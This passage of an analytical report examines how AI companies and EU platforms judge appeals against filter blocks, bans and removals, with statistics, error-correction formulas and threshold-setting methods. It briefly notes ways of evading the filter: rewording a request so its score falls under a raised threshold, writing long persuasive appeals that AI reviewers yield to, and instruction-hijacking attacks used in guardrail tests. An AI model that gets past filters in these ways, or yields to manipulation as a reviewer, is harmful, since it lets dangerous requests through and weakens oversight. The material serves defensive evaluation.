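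Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of valid reports and wrongly upholds 5% of invalid ones. Of the 184 reports, the reviewer will uphold on average

0.90 × 124 + 0.05 × 60 = 114.6

This is 62%, although 67% are valid. The company can recover the true share with the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, which is the correction already applied to random audits. Write *p* for the share upheld, *θ* for the true valid share, *a* for the share of valid reports that the reviewer upholds and *b* for the share of invalid ones. Then

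*p* = *aθ* + *b*(1 − *θ*)

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.623 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.67

The formula corrects the total but not the individual decisions. The reviewer still rejected about 12 valid reports and upheld three invalid ones, and the calculation doesn't show which reports those were.

It also needs the right error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that these are unknown in practice. The next table shows what the company would conclude from the same 62% if it assumed different error rates.

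| Assumed share of valid reports upheld | Assumed share of invalid reports upheld | Estimated valid share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 90% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 5% | 76% |
| 60% | 5% | 104% |
| 90% | 65% | −11% |

The last two results are impossible, so the company would at least notice that something was wrong, but it would have no such warning with 60% or 76%.

To estimate the reviewer's error rates, the company can give the reviewer reports that specialists have already settled. But a small set may mislead the company. If the set includes ten invalid reports, a reviewer who wrongly upholds 5% of such reports has a 60% chance of making no errors on them, and one who wrongly upholds 25% would also make none about one time in 18. For example, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one of its error rates on only three labelled items, and three of its four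 corrected figures came out below zero.

The estimate can also become much more uncertain when *a* − *b* is small, meaning that reviewers can barely distinguish valid reports from invalid ones (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With *a* at 60% and *b* at 45%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of nearly seven points in the estimate. If a reviewer upholds no reports, no correction can recover the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found this with an automated judge that had flagged nothing in one batch of conversations.

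Error rates can also differ between subjects. The 124 valid reports include 50 on biology research. If the reviewer upheld every valid report on other subjects but only 75% of those on biology, the overall rate would still be 90%. Dividing the 37.5 upheld biology reports by 90% would give an estimate of about 42 valid ones instead of the actual 50. The company therefore needs settled cases from each subject.

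### AI reviewers

People would need about 3,300 hours to read all 20,000 of the week's blocks, so a company has good reason to try AI models as reviewers. But these models have some of the same biases as people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 222 commercial messages that another classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. An AI reviewer that sees the filter's decision may therefore uphold too many wrongful blocks.

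A model checking a report may wrongly accept it if shown the user's appeal. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models accepted a rival answer to a multiple-choice question more readily when a user raised it as an objection than when they compared both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made the models more likely to give in, even when its conclusion was wrong. A dishonest user could exploit this by writing a long, plausible appeal.

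A company might also show an AI reviewer similar past reports to make its decisions consistent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with borderline refund and insurance claims. When the past cases were near-copies of the new claim, changing their recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. If safety reviews work the same way, one early mistake on a common type of block could be repeated in many later reports.

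What the AI reviewer is asked also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three AI judges on explanations for denied requests. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying which explanations accurately told people what to change. Two of the three judges did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. By analogy, a company might ask an AI reviewer which line of the policy forbids a request, instead of whether the block was correct.

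*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason to worry that AI reviewers will overlook good complaints. In 1,000 cases from real conversations where a user had criticised an answer, models revised the answer with and without seeing the criticism. A large model fixed 89% of the faults when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. A small model fixed 53% with the criticism and 26% without it.

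They then had a stronger AI judge compare the two revisions in cases where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the fault. The judge preferred that revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In tests on deliberately damaged answers, the large model was also worse at judging faults it couldn't fix without help. The researchers think users supply information the models lack, and that a judge without this information favors improvements in style.

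These percentages are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each fault had been fixed. People who checked a sample of its decisions on real conversations agreed with it poorly (*κ* = 0.24). Agreement was better on the damaged answers (*κ* = 0.81), where the judge preferred the fixed answer in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's.

The study didn't test safety filters, but part of its explanation probably applies to them. A toxicologist may know a phrase is routine in the field, but an AI reviewer without this information could misread the request just as the filter did. The reviewer would then reject a valid report, and its agreement with the filter would look like evidence that the block was correct.

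The improvement from 70% to 89% applies less well here. In the study, a revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked for in their criticism. When someone complains about a correct block, doing what they ask would release a forbidden answer. A company also can't use the 34% or 54% as *a* in the Rogan–Gladen formula, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from deciding whether a policy allows a request.

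The company can reduce each plea to claims that staff can check, such as "the user's employer owns this server", so that an AI reviewer can use what users know without being exposed to their persuasion. The AI reviewer first judges the request alone, then judges it again with the verified claims. The company can also have people and AI models review the same reports separately. *Guarding with Judgment* sent a label to adjudication whenever two people disagreed on it, and also in 932 cases where they agreed but a model's independent assessment differed.

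## What appeals against bans and content removals show

AI companies publish very little data on how many complaints about blocked requests they uphold. More is public about appeals against account bans and post removals, which also ask a company to reconsider a decision that software often made. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in reversal, which is easy to mistake for an error rate.

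### Anthropic's ban figures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it overturned. The counts below come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from these rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned as a share of bans |
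|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

OpenAI publishes no comparable table of bans and appeals, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page that collects such figures.

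Unlike a blocked request, a ban shuts a person out of the service entirely, and it may have nothing to do with a safety filter. In its 2026 updates, Anthropic lists violations of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on supported regions as grounds for a ban, but it doesn't break the totals down by reason. Someone banned for using Claude in an unsupported country therefore counts the same as someone banned for asking for help with a weapon.

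### What the 2026 figures support

Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.37% of all bans in that period were wrong. The actual error rate could be higher, because users did not appeal about 11 million bans, and the figures don't show how many of those were wrong.

Another estimate applies the overturn rate of 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans, which gives about 1.2 million wrongful ones. But this assumes that bans were wrong equally often whether or not anyone appealed. People who know they did nothing wrong probably appeal more readily than people who know they broke the rules, in which case 1.2 million is too high. The estimate could also be too low. Someone who had tried Claude once might not bother to appeal even a wrongful ban, while a business that resells access to accounts would have money at stake and could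 automate its appeals.

If Anthropic decided every appeal and made no mistakes, it correctly rejected 356,000 of them. The number of wrongful bans could then be anywhere from 42,000 to about 11.04 million, depending on how many of the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. Dividing the 42,000 reversals by the share of wrongly banned users who appeal would give a single estimate, but nobody outside Anthropic knows that share. The next table shows how the estimate changes with it.

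| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Estimated wrongful bans | Share of all bans | Correctly banned users who appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 140,000 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% | 3.1% |

All four rows fit Anthropic's published totals equally well. The last column barely changes from row to row, so even a good estimate of how often rule-breakers appeal wouldn't be enough to identify the right row. Reviewer mistakes would widen the range further.

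Anthropic could narrow the range by auditing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about 105 wrongful bans if the first row were correct and about four if the last row were.

### Why the overturn rate tripled

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but reversals grew about 25-fold. At the earlier overturn rate, the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would have led to about 13,000 reversals, about 29,000 fewer than the actual number.

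One faulty detection rule could account for the entire increase in overturned bans. If it wrongly banned a large group of people and 29,000 of them appealed successfully, the overturn rate would triple even if Anthropic's other bans were as accurate as before.

The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic's 2025 updates mentioned only usage policy violations, and the January 2026 update was the first to include grounds concerning terms and regions. The new wording can't explain the jump by itself, because that update covers the second half of 2025, when the overturn rate was still 3.3%. But Anthropic may have enforced these rules on many more accounts in 2026, and some violations are easier to disprove than others. For example, a user can show where they live more easily than why they asked about a toxin.

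Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a saved comparison of two versions of a help page, shows that Anthropic was introducing identity checks for some uses in this period. If banned users could also clear up doubts by proving who they were, more appeals would succeed, including some against bans that might have been reasonable on the evidence Anthropic had at the time.

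Stricter enforcement could have produced more mistakes as well as more bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that tighter restrictions on rule-breaking customers could slow its growth. These customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Alternatively, the bans may have stayed as accurate as before while Anthropic's reviewers became more careful or more lenient.

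Delays between appeals and decisions explain little of the rise. Some reversals in early 2026 may concern appeals from late 2025, but people filed only 52,000 appeals then. Even if Anthropic had decided all of them in 2026, they would have led to only about 1,700 reversals at the old rate.

### How social platforms judge complaints

Much larger numbers come from social media and online shops, because the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept complaints and publish the results. In the two years after the law took effect, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

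*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives newer figures for the largest platforms. In the second half of 2025, those that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the decisions, at least in part. The average conceals very large differences:

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
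| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN (online shop) | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Meta's two largest services, Instagram and Facebook, appear to account for another 15.3 million complaints, with reversal rates of 39.9% for one and 30.1% for the other. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the average excludes it.

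These rates don't rank the services by accuracy. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it is reluctant to admit them, or that many of its users file hopeless complaints. The last explanation has some support, because YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year, compared with fewer than 140,000 on all the other services together. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so the same figures could also result from it wrongly rejecting many complaints.

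A high rate of successful appeals is just as ambiguous. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that the online shops restore many product listings after a second look. But some sellers may win by supplying a document that was missing the first time, in which case the first decision was defensible given what the shop knew. Reviewers of dual-use requests to an AI model are in a similar position when a user sends them a signed contract.

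The totals also mix complaints about opposite errors. Under the Act, people can complain when a platform removes their post or when it leaves up a post they reported. The 39.1% reversal rate covers both kinds of complaint, so it isn't the share of contested posts that platforms admitted to wrongly removing.

### What happens when outsiders decide

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its content moderation decisions. The Centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff check the platform's decision against the platform's own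 policies, taking human rights into account, which is close to the test for a wrongful block.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. It discusses two possible explanations: the cases that reach this stage may be the stronger ones, or platforms may judge their own decisions too generously.

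A third explanation is that platforms often don't send the disputed content. When Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive it within 30 days, the Centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging the case. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, lists 7,378 default decisions, 1,714 reversals after review and 1,193 decisions in which the Centre agreed with the platform. The overturn rate is 88% if default decisions count as reversals and 59% if they are left out. If the platforms' totals include default decisions, these could explain much of the 85.5%.

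Older figures have the same weakness. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), the Centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on up to August 2025, but that share includes default decisions. The European Commission puts the overturn rate at 52% for cases that outside bodies closed in the first half of 2025.

Even the 59% depends on which cases the platforms allowed the Centre to see:

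| Dispute | Eligible cases | Cases reviewed with the content | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

The Centre reviewed fewer than 3% of the eligible disputes about suspended accounts. For each dispute, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, and others send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. If platforms send the content mainly when they are confident of their decision, the true overturn rate would be higher than 35%. If they can find the content only in recent or simple cases, the true rate could be higher or lower. For AI companies, missing logs can likewise distort an overturn rate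 as badly as missing complaints.

The Centre's figures have one advantage over complaints about AI filters because they include both kinds of error. On restricted goods and services, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. These cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that platforms were too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech. The overturn rates for removals alone would not have shown the apparent leniency.

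Success rates also depend on who brings the cases. Three civil-society groups supplied over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and the Centre decided 68% of these in their favour. For the Slovak group digiQ, one of the three, the rate was 84%. Groups like these know the policies and look for clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often platforms misjudge an ordinary post.

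### How the cost of appealing changes the overturn rate

A difficult appeal process can raise the overturn rate without any change in the original decisions, because people who expect to lose are the first to give up.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. With a one-click appeal button, half of the wronged users and a fifth of the others appeal. The platform receives 50 valid appeals and 180 invalid ones, so a perfect reviewer would overturn 22%. If the platform used a long form instead, and only 10% of the wronged users and 1% of the others filled it in, the same reviewer would receive ten valid appeals and nine invalid ones and overturn 53%. The platform would make the same 100 mistakes either way, but it would correct 50 of them with the button and only ten with the form.

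In Europe, too, appeals that take more effort succeed more often. Complaining to the platform is free and easy, and 39% of those complaints succeed. Users sent outside bodies only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided, and 59% of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe could review succeeded. However, outside disputes involve a different reviewer as well as more effort, so these figures can't show how much each contributes to the higher success rate. Platforms could separate the two effects by sending an outside body a random sample of the complaints they had rejected, which would take no extra effort from users.

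The differences between services must depend more on the kind of decision and the kind of person who contests it than on the cost of complaining. YouTube and Google Shopping belong to the same company, and both have to accept complaints free of charge, yet one reversed 9.6% of contested decisions and the other 90.3%.

Money can also influence the companies and the dispute bodies. Under the Act, disputes are free or nearly free for users, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. RTÉ (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe will fund its work by charging platforms for each case, which gives it a financial reason to attract disputes. To keep this from affecting rulings, the Act requires that the pay of a dispute body's members not depend on who wins.

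### What the Digital Services Act requires

A user whose post is removed must first receive a statement of reasons. According to a summary by TaskUs, a moderation contractor, the statement should cover what the platform did and why, how it used automated tools, which rule the post broke and how to contest the decision. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, adds that the law requires this explanation to be clear and easy to understand. The developer sergeykomlev had no such explanation when appealing against OpenAI's cyber-abuse warning.

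The user then has at least six months after the decision to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces this part of the law.

The next step is an outside body like Appeals Centre Europe. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires national regulators to certify that these bodies are independent and have the necessary expertise. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body can't impose its decision on the platform, and the user can still go to court.

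The Act also requires a platform to stop handling complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must judge each case individually by the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's submissions, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent. Considering the share protects people who complain often but are usually right, whereas a simple cap of, for example, five complaints a week would restrict them too.

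An AI company that copied this rule would need to apply the word "manifestly" carefully. If a virologist complains about 20 blocked questions that the company meant to block, all 20 complaints will fail. But each may still be a reasonable objection to the policy, and a company that stopped reading them would lose an expert's opinion.

Platforms don't always carry out these duties well. KPMG compared the audits that the Act requires and found that the content-moderation rules drew the most negative opinions from auditors in 2024/2025, especially the rules on internal complaints, misuse and "trusted flaggers", the approved organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority.

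### Which AI services the Act reaches

These rights apply only partly to chatbots. Husovec explains that the Act puts the fewest duties on services that just transmit data, more on those that host users' content, and most on "online platforms", the hosting services that face the public. The duty to run a complaint system and users' right to go to an outside body apply to online platforms. A private conversation with an AI model doesn't fit this category well, since nobody else sees it.

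Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the law applies only to "some aspects" of Claude.ai, and that the company's classifiers also protect aspects outside the law's scope. The report mentions web addresses that Anthropic and its search provider block, which suggests that search is one of the covered features. A user whom the same company's classifiers wrongly block in an ordinary chat could therefore have no right to complain under the Act. The Act's strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly EU users, and Anthropic has far fewer.

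OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more services, including ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints, but the letter doesn't specify which ones. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and counts two actions against one piece of content separately. Dividing OpenAI's reversals by its suspensions would therefore give a figure with quite a different meaning from Anthropic's.

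On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to public security and fundamental rights.

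How the EU classifies ChatGPT matters for appeals. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform category would have brought content-moderation duties. It would also have brought legal protection designed for companies that host other people's content, which is a poor fit for a chatbot's own answers. Under the search engine classification, a request for a list of election candidates should fall under the Digital Services Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

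OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could count as one of these systems. If regulators agreed, OpenAI might have to consider whether its filters restrict lawful requests too much. This duty would apply to the filters as a whole, and a student whose chemistry question was blocked still couldn't demand a review of that decision.

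### Why most people do not appeal

Over 96% of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. Many of the people affected presumably knew they had broken a rule, but experience in Europe suggests other reasons too, such as not knowing that they can appeal. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that Appeals Centre Europe has called outside dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret".

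Platforms have little incentive to correct this, since every dispute costs them money. In July 2025, a network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to tell its users more clearly that these bodies exist. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but when the Centre published its 2026 report, TikTok still hadn't replied to a follow-up message sent in December. Pinterest's users sent the Centre only eight eligible disputes in about seven months. Pinterest has fewer users than the other platforms, but the Centre has also suggested that Pinterest could explain the option better.

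People also use the wrong channel. Nearly half of the 24,000 disputes the Centre received were ineligible because they lacked necessary information or concerned a subject it doesn't cover, such as copyright or hacked accounts. A count of valid disputes leaves out these users, even though they objected.

Past experience may discourage others from appealing. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, objections to bans often went unheard before the Act. Someone who got no answer has little reason to try again. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and such delays may also discourage appeals.

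Appeals can rise quickly when these obstacles shrink. Eligible disputes grew from 177 a month to 1,595 between April 2025 and March 2026. During that time, the Centre began accepting cases about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and organisations started sending cases in bulk. These changes are a much more likely explanation for the growth than a ninefold increase in platform mistakes.

### Whether platforms learn from reversals

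Reversing a mistaken ban or removal helps other users only if the platform finds out why the mistake happened and corrects the rule or classifier behind it. There is little public evidence that platforms do this. The Act requires them to publish how many disputes they lost before outside bodies and what share of those decisions they implemented, but a platform may implement a decision just by restoring one post.

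Appeals Centre Europe says it still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions. Of the more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from the three civil-society groups, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In one case, a Romanian user appealed after TikTok suspended their account over a post it treated as hate speech. The Centre found that the post degraded nobody, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the penalty. The Centre doesn't say whether TikTok also checked other posts that its systems had misclassified in the same way.

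The Centre's decisions contain information that could improve a classifier. Most of digiQ's cases concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. This suggests that the filters are weak in Slovak, which is far more useful for an engineer to know than an overall overturn rate.

The most encouraging figures come from a November 2025 announcement, quoted on No AI Lockout's page, that Google had reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers by over 80% and was resolving appeals 70% faster. To measure that reduction, Google must have some way of identifying incorrect suspensions, and successful appeals would be an obvious one. But if Google counts only the suspensions that advertisers contest, the number could also have fallen because fewer advertisers appealed.

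### From removed posts to blocked requests

A removed post still exists, so the platform can put it back. In December 2025, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A blocked request leaves nothing comparable to restore. By the time a reviewer decides that a nurse's question about an overdose was harmless, the nurse will have rephrased it, asked another model or looked up the answer elsewhere.

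People whose requests were blocked have less reason to appeal than people who lost a post or an account, because most of the benefit of an appeal goes to whoever asks a similar question later. The share of wrongful blocks that users report is therefore probably well below the share of wrongful removals that they contest. Anthropic's 3.5% appeal rate for bans would be a poor estimate of how often users report wrongful blocks, because a ban is much more like a removed post than a blocked request. The account stays closed until the company reopens it.

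People attacked by a hateful post can see it and complain if a platform leaves it online, but when an AI filter lets a harmful request through, usually only the person who wanted the answer knows. An AI company that relied on appeals would therefore hear almost entirely from people who thought its filters were too strict, however lenient the filters had become. It has to look for missed harm in other ways, such as by hiring people to try to get past the filters.

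Overturned bans are also less informative to an engineer than overturned blocks. A successful complaint about a single block identifies the text that the filter misclassified. A ban may be based on dozens of requests, or on none if the company banned the user for their location. Unless the reviewer records which requests the filter misclassified, a reversal shows only that the company was wrong about the user.

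The Act's statement of reasons would be easy to adapt, because a notice that named the flagged request and the rule would contain most of it. Instead of restoring a post, the company could tell the user when it had corrected the filter, so that they could send the request again. For a researcher who meets the same block every day, that would be almost as useful as getting a post back.

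## From confirmed reports to a new threshold

Once reviewers have confirmed a batch of wrongful blocks, the company has to decide whether to change the filter and by how much. It can't decide from the reports alone, because every useful filter blocks some harmless requests. A threshold is too strict only if the benefit to users of raising it would outweigh the harm from the additional harmful requests the filter would let through.

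### The cost rule

Write *p* for the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking the request costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(wrongful block) on average, and answering it costs *p* × *C*(missed harm). Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *C*(missed harm) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(wrongful block)

Solving for *p* gives the rule. The company should block when

*p* > *C*(wrongful block) / (*C*(wrongful block) + *C*(missed harm))

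Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version, in which correct decisions can have costs too.

Suppose a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.001. Out of 1,000 requests exactly at the cut-off, 999 are harmless and one is harmful. Blocking them all causes 999 wrongful blocks, and answering them all causes one missed harm, which is equally bad.

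A filter can therefore make many wrongful blocks without being too strict. Half of the hypothetical filter's 20,000 weekly blocks are wrongful, but with this cost ratio the filter might be too lenient if more than one in 1,000 of the requests just below its threshold is harmful. The same reasoning can justify a safety margin. In Elkan's example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

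The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms, but people can disagree enormously about that ratio. A ratio of 99 gives a cut-off of 1%, and a ratio of 9,999 gives 0.01%. Reports can help estimate one side of the ratio, because users can describe the harm a block caused them, such as a missed deadline or a patient kept waiting.

Elkan also warns against measuring the harm from the two kinds of error against different baselines. A company could make this mistake with a safety filter if it assumed that a blocked student would find the answer in a textbook, so the block did little harm, but didn't assume the same about an attacker. If the textbook contains the answer, missing the attacker's request does less harm too.

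### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a filter's score often isn't one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a cost-based threshold can't guarantee error rates if the classifier is overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared ways to correct the scores of language models used as filters. Measuring the filter's bias on a blank input and correcting for it worked best on users' prompts, while rescaling the scores helped more with the models' answers.

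Training data can distort the scores as well. Suppose engineers train a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but only one real request in 10,000 is harmful. If the filter's scores are correct probabilities for the training examples, a result that Elkan proves gives

real odds of harm = *s* / (1 − *s*) × 1 / 9,999

A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of just under 1%, and the probability cut-off of 0.001 corresponds to a score of about 0.91. If the company mistakenly set the cut-off at a raw score of 0.001, it would block even requests with a one-in-ten-million chance of being harmful.

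This correction assumes that real harmful and harmless requests resemble the training examples of each kind, which is doubtful for synthetic text. A safer method is to divide the scores into bands and have reviewers judge a random sample from each. This requires only that the score rank requests in roughly the right order. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a similar shortcut, in which engineers add up the errors on a set of labelled examples, weighted by seriousness, at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

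### Why valid complaints can't set the threshold

Suppose the company confirms 50 complaints about requests that scored just above the threshold. If people with harmful requests don't complain, the company could receive the same 50 complaints whether 0.01% or 5% of the requests in that score range were harmful. The first rate is a tenth of the 0.1% cut-off, and the second is 50 times the cut-off. Another 500 valid complaints wouldn't help the company tell which rate was correct.

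Complaints also rarely reveal harm that the filter missed, so a company that adjusted its threshold using complaints alone would keep finding reasons to loosen the filter and hardly any to tighten it.

To estimate what share of the requests in a band is harmful, reviewers need a random sample. If the share is *h*, the chance that *n* random requests include no harmful ones is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* at 0.001, this chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. So if reviewers examine about 3,000 random requests and find none harmful, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the requests in the band are harmful.

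The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* clean cases. Fifty clean cases would therefore give a limit of about 6%, even if reviewers had drawn them at random.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result is strong evidence about common harms, since 299 clean cases can rule out a rate of 1%, but weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that 520 clean cases would multiply the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

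The company needs a larger sample if reviewers find any harmful requests:

| Harmful requests found | Random cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,800 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) found the same pattern with a looser standard. To show with 90% confidence that a control system fails less than 5% of the time, testers need 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three do.

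The company should choose the sample size in advance. If it kept adding cases until the result looked good enough, it would wrongly clear dangerous bands more than 5% of the time.

Safe bands can fail this test too. If 0.05% of the requests in a band are harmful, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing none. Even at 0.01%, about one sample in four would contain at least one harmful request. If a sample did, the company would need to review more cases or leave the band blocked.

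Reviewer errors add to the work. If reviewers recognise only 90% of harmful requests, the company needs about 3,300 clean cases. If they also call 1% of harmless requests harmful, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, ten times as many as the three harmful requests expected at the limit. A specialist would have to check each alarm. Just the first reading of all 3,000 cases, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours.

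The 95% standard is optional, because the cost rule needs only the company's best estimate of *p*. If the company started by treating every possible harm rate as equally likely, 999 clean random cases would bring its average estimate below 0.1%. That is about a third as many cases as the 95% standard requires, but the number depends on the starting assumption. A company that already had evidence of attackers using the band would need more.

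### From a suspicion to a release

Valid reports are still useful for deciding where to spend those hours. In the hypothetical week, users sent 50 valid reports on biology research. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.90, and 45 of these reports are about requests that scored between 0.90 and 0.93. This band is a good candidate for an audit, and engineers might consider raising the biology threshold to 0.93.

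The band contains about 900 blocks a week. Over four weeks, the company collects 3,600, and reviewers draw 3,000 of them at random. A company that keeps text for only 30 days would have little time to spare. A subject with fewer blocks might never produce enough cases before the company deleted the earliest ones.

If the reviewers find no harmful requests, their finding describes the band under the old threshold, when attackers had no reason to aim for it. After the change, an attacker could reword a request until its score fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and the filter would let it through.

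The company therefore also needs a harmful test set, including jailbreaks, to see what the new threshold would miss. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, describe how to choose a setting with such a set. For a filter that produces scores, the steps are:

1. Set a limit on the share of attacks the filter may miss.
2. Try several thresholds on harmful requests that engineers haven't used to build the filter.
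3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the share missed at each threshold.
4. Among the thresholds that stay within the limit, choose the one that allows the most harmless requests.

Testing more thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. If a threshold may miss at most 1% of harmful requests and the permitted chance of error is 5%, a single candidate passes if it blocks all of 299 harmful test requests. The number rises to 459 with five candidates.

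Jawad and colleagues tested their approach on four datasets covering attempts to hijack a model's instructions or extract confidential information. The settings they chose consistently kept missed attacks within the limit on new test examples, and looser limits let more harmless requests through. But the guarantee applies only to attacks that resemble those in the test set, so it doesn't cover newly invented techniques.

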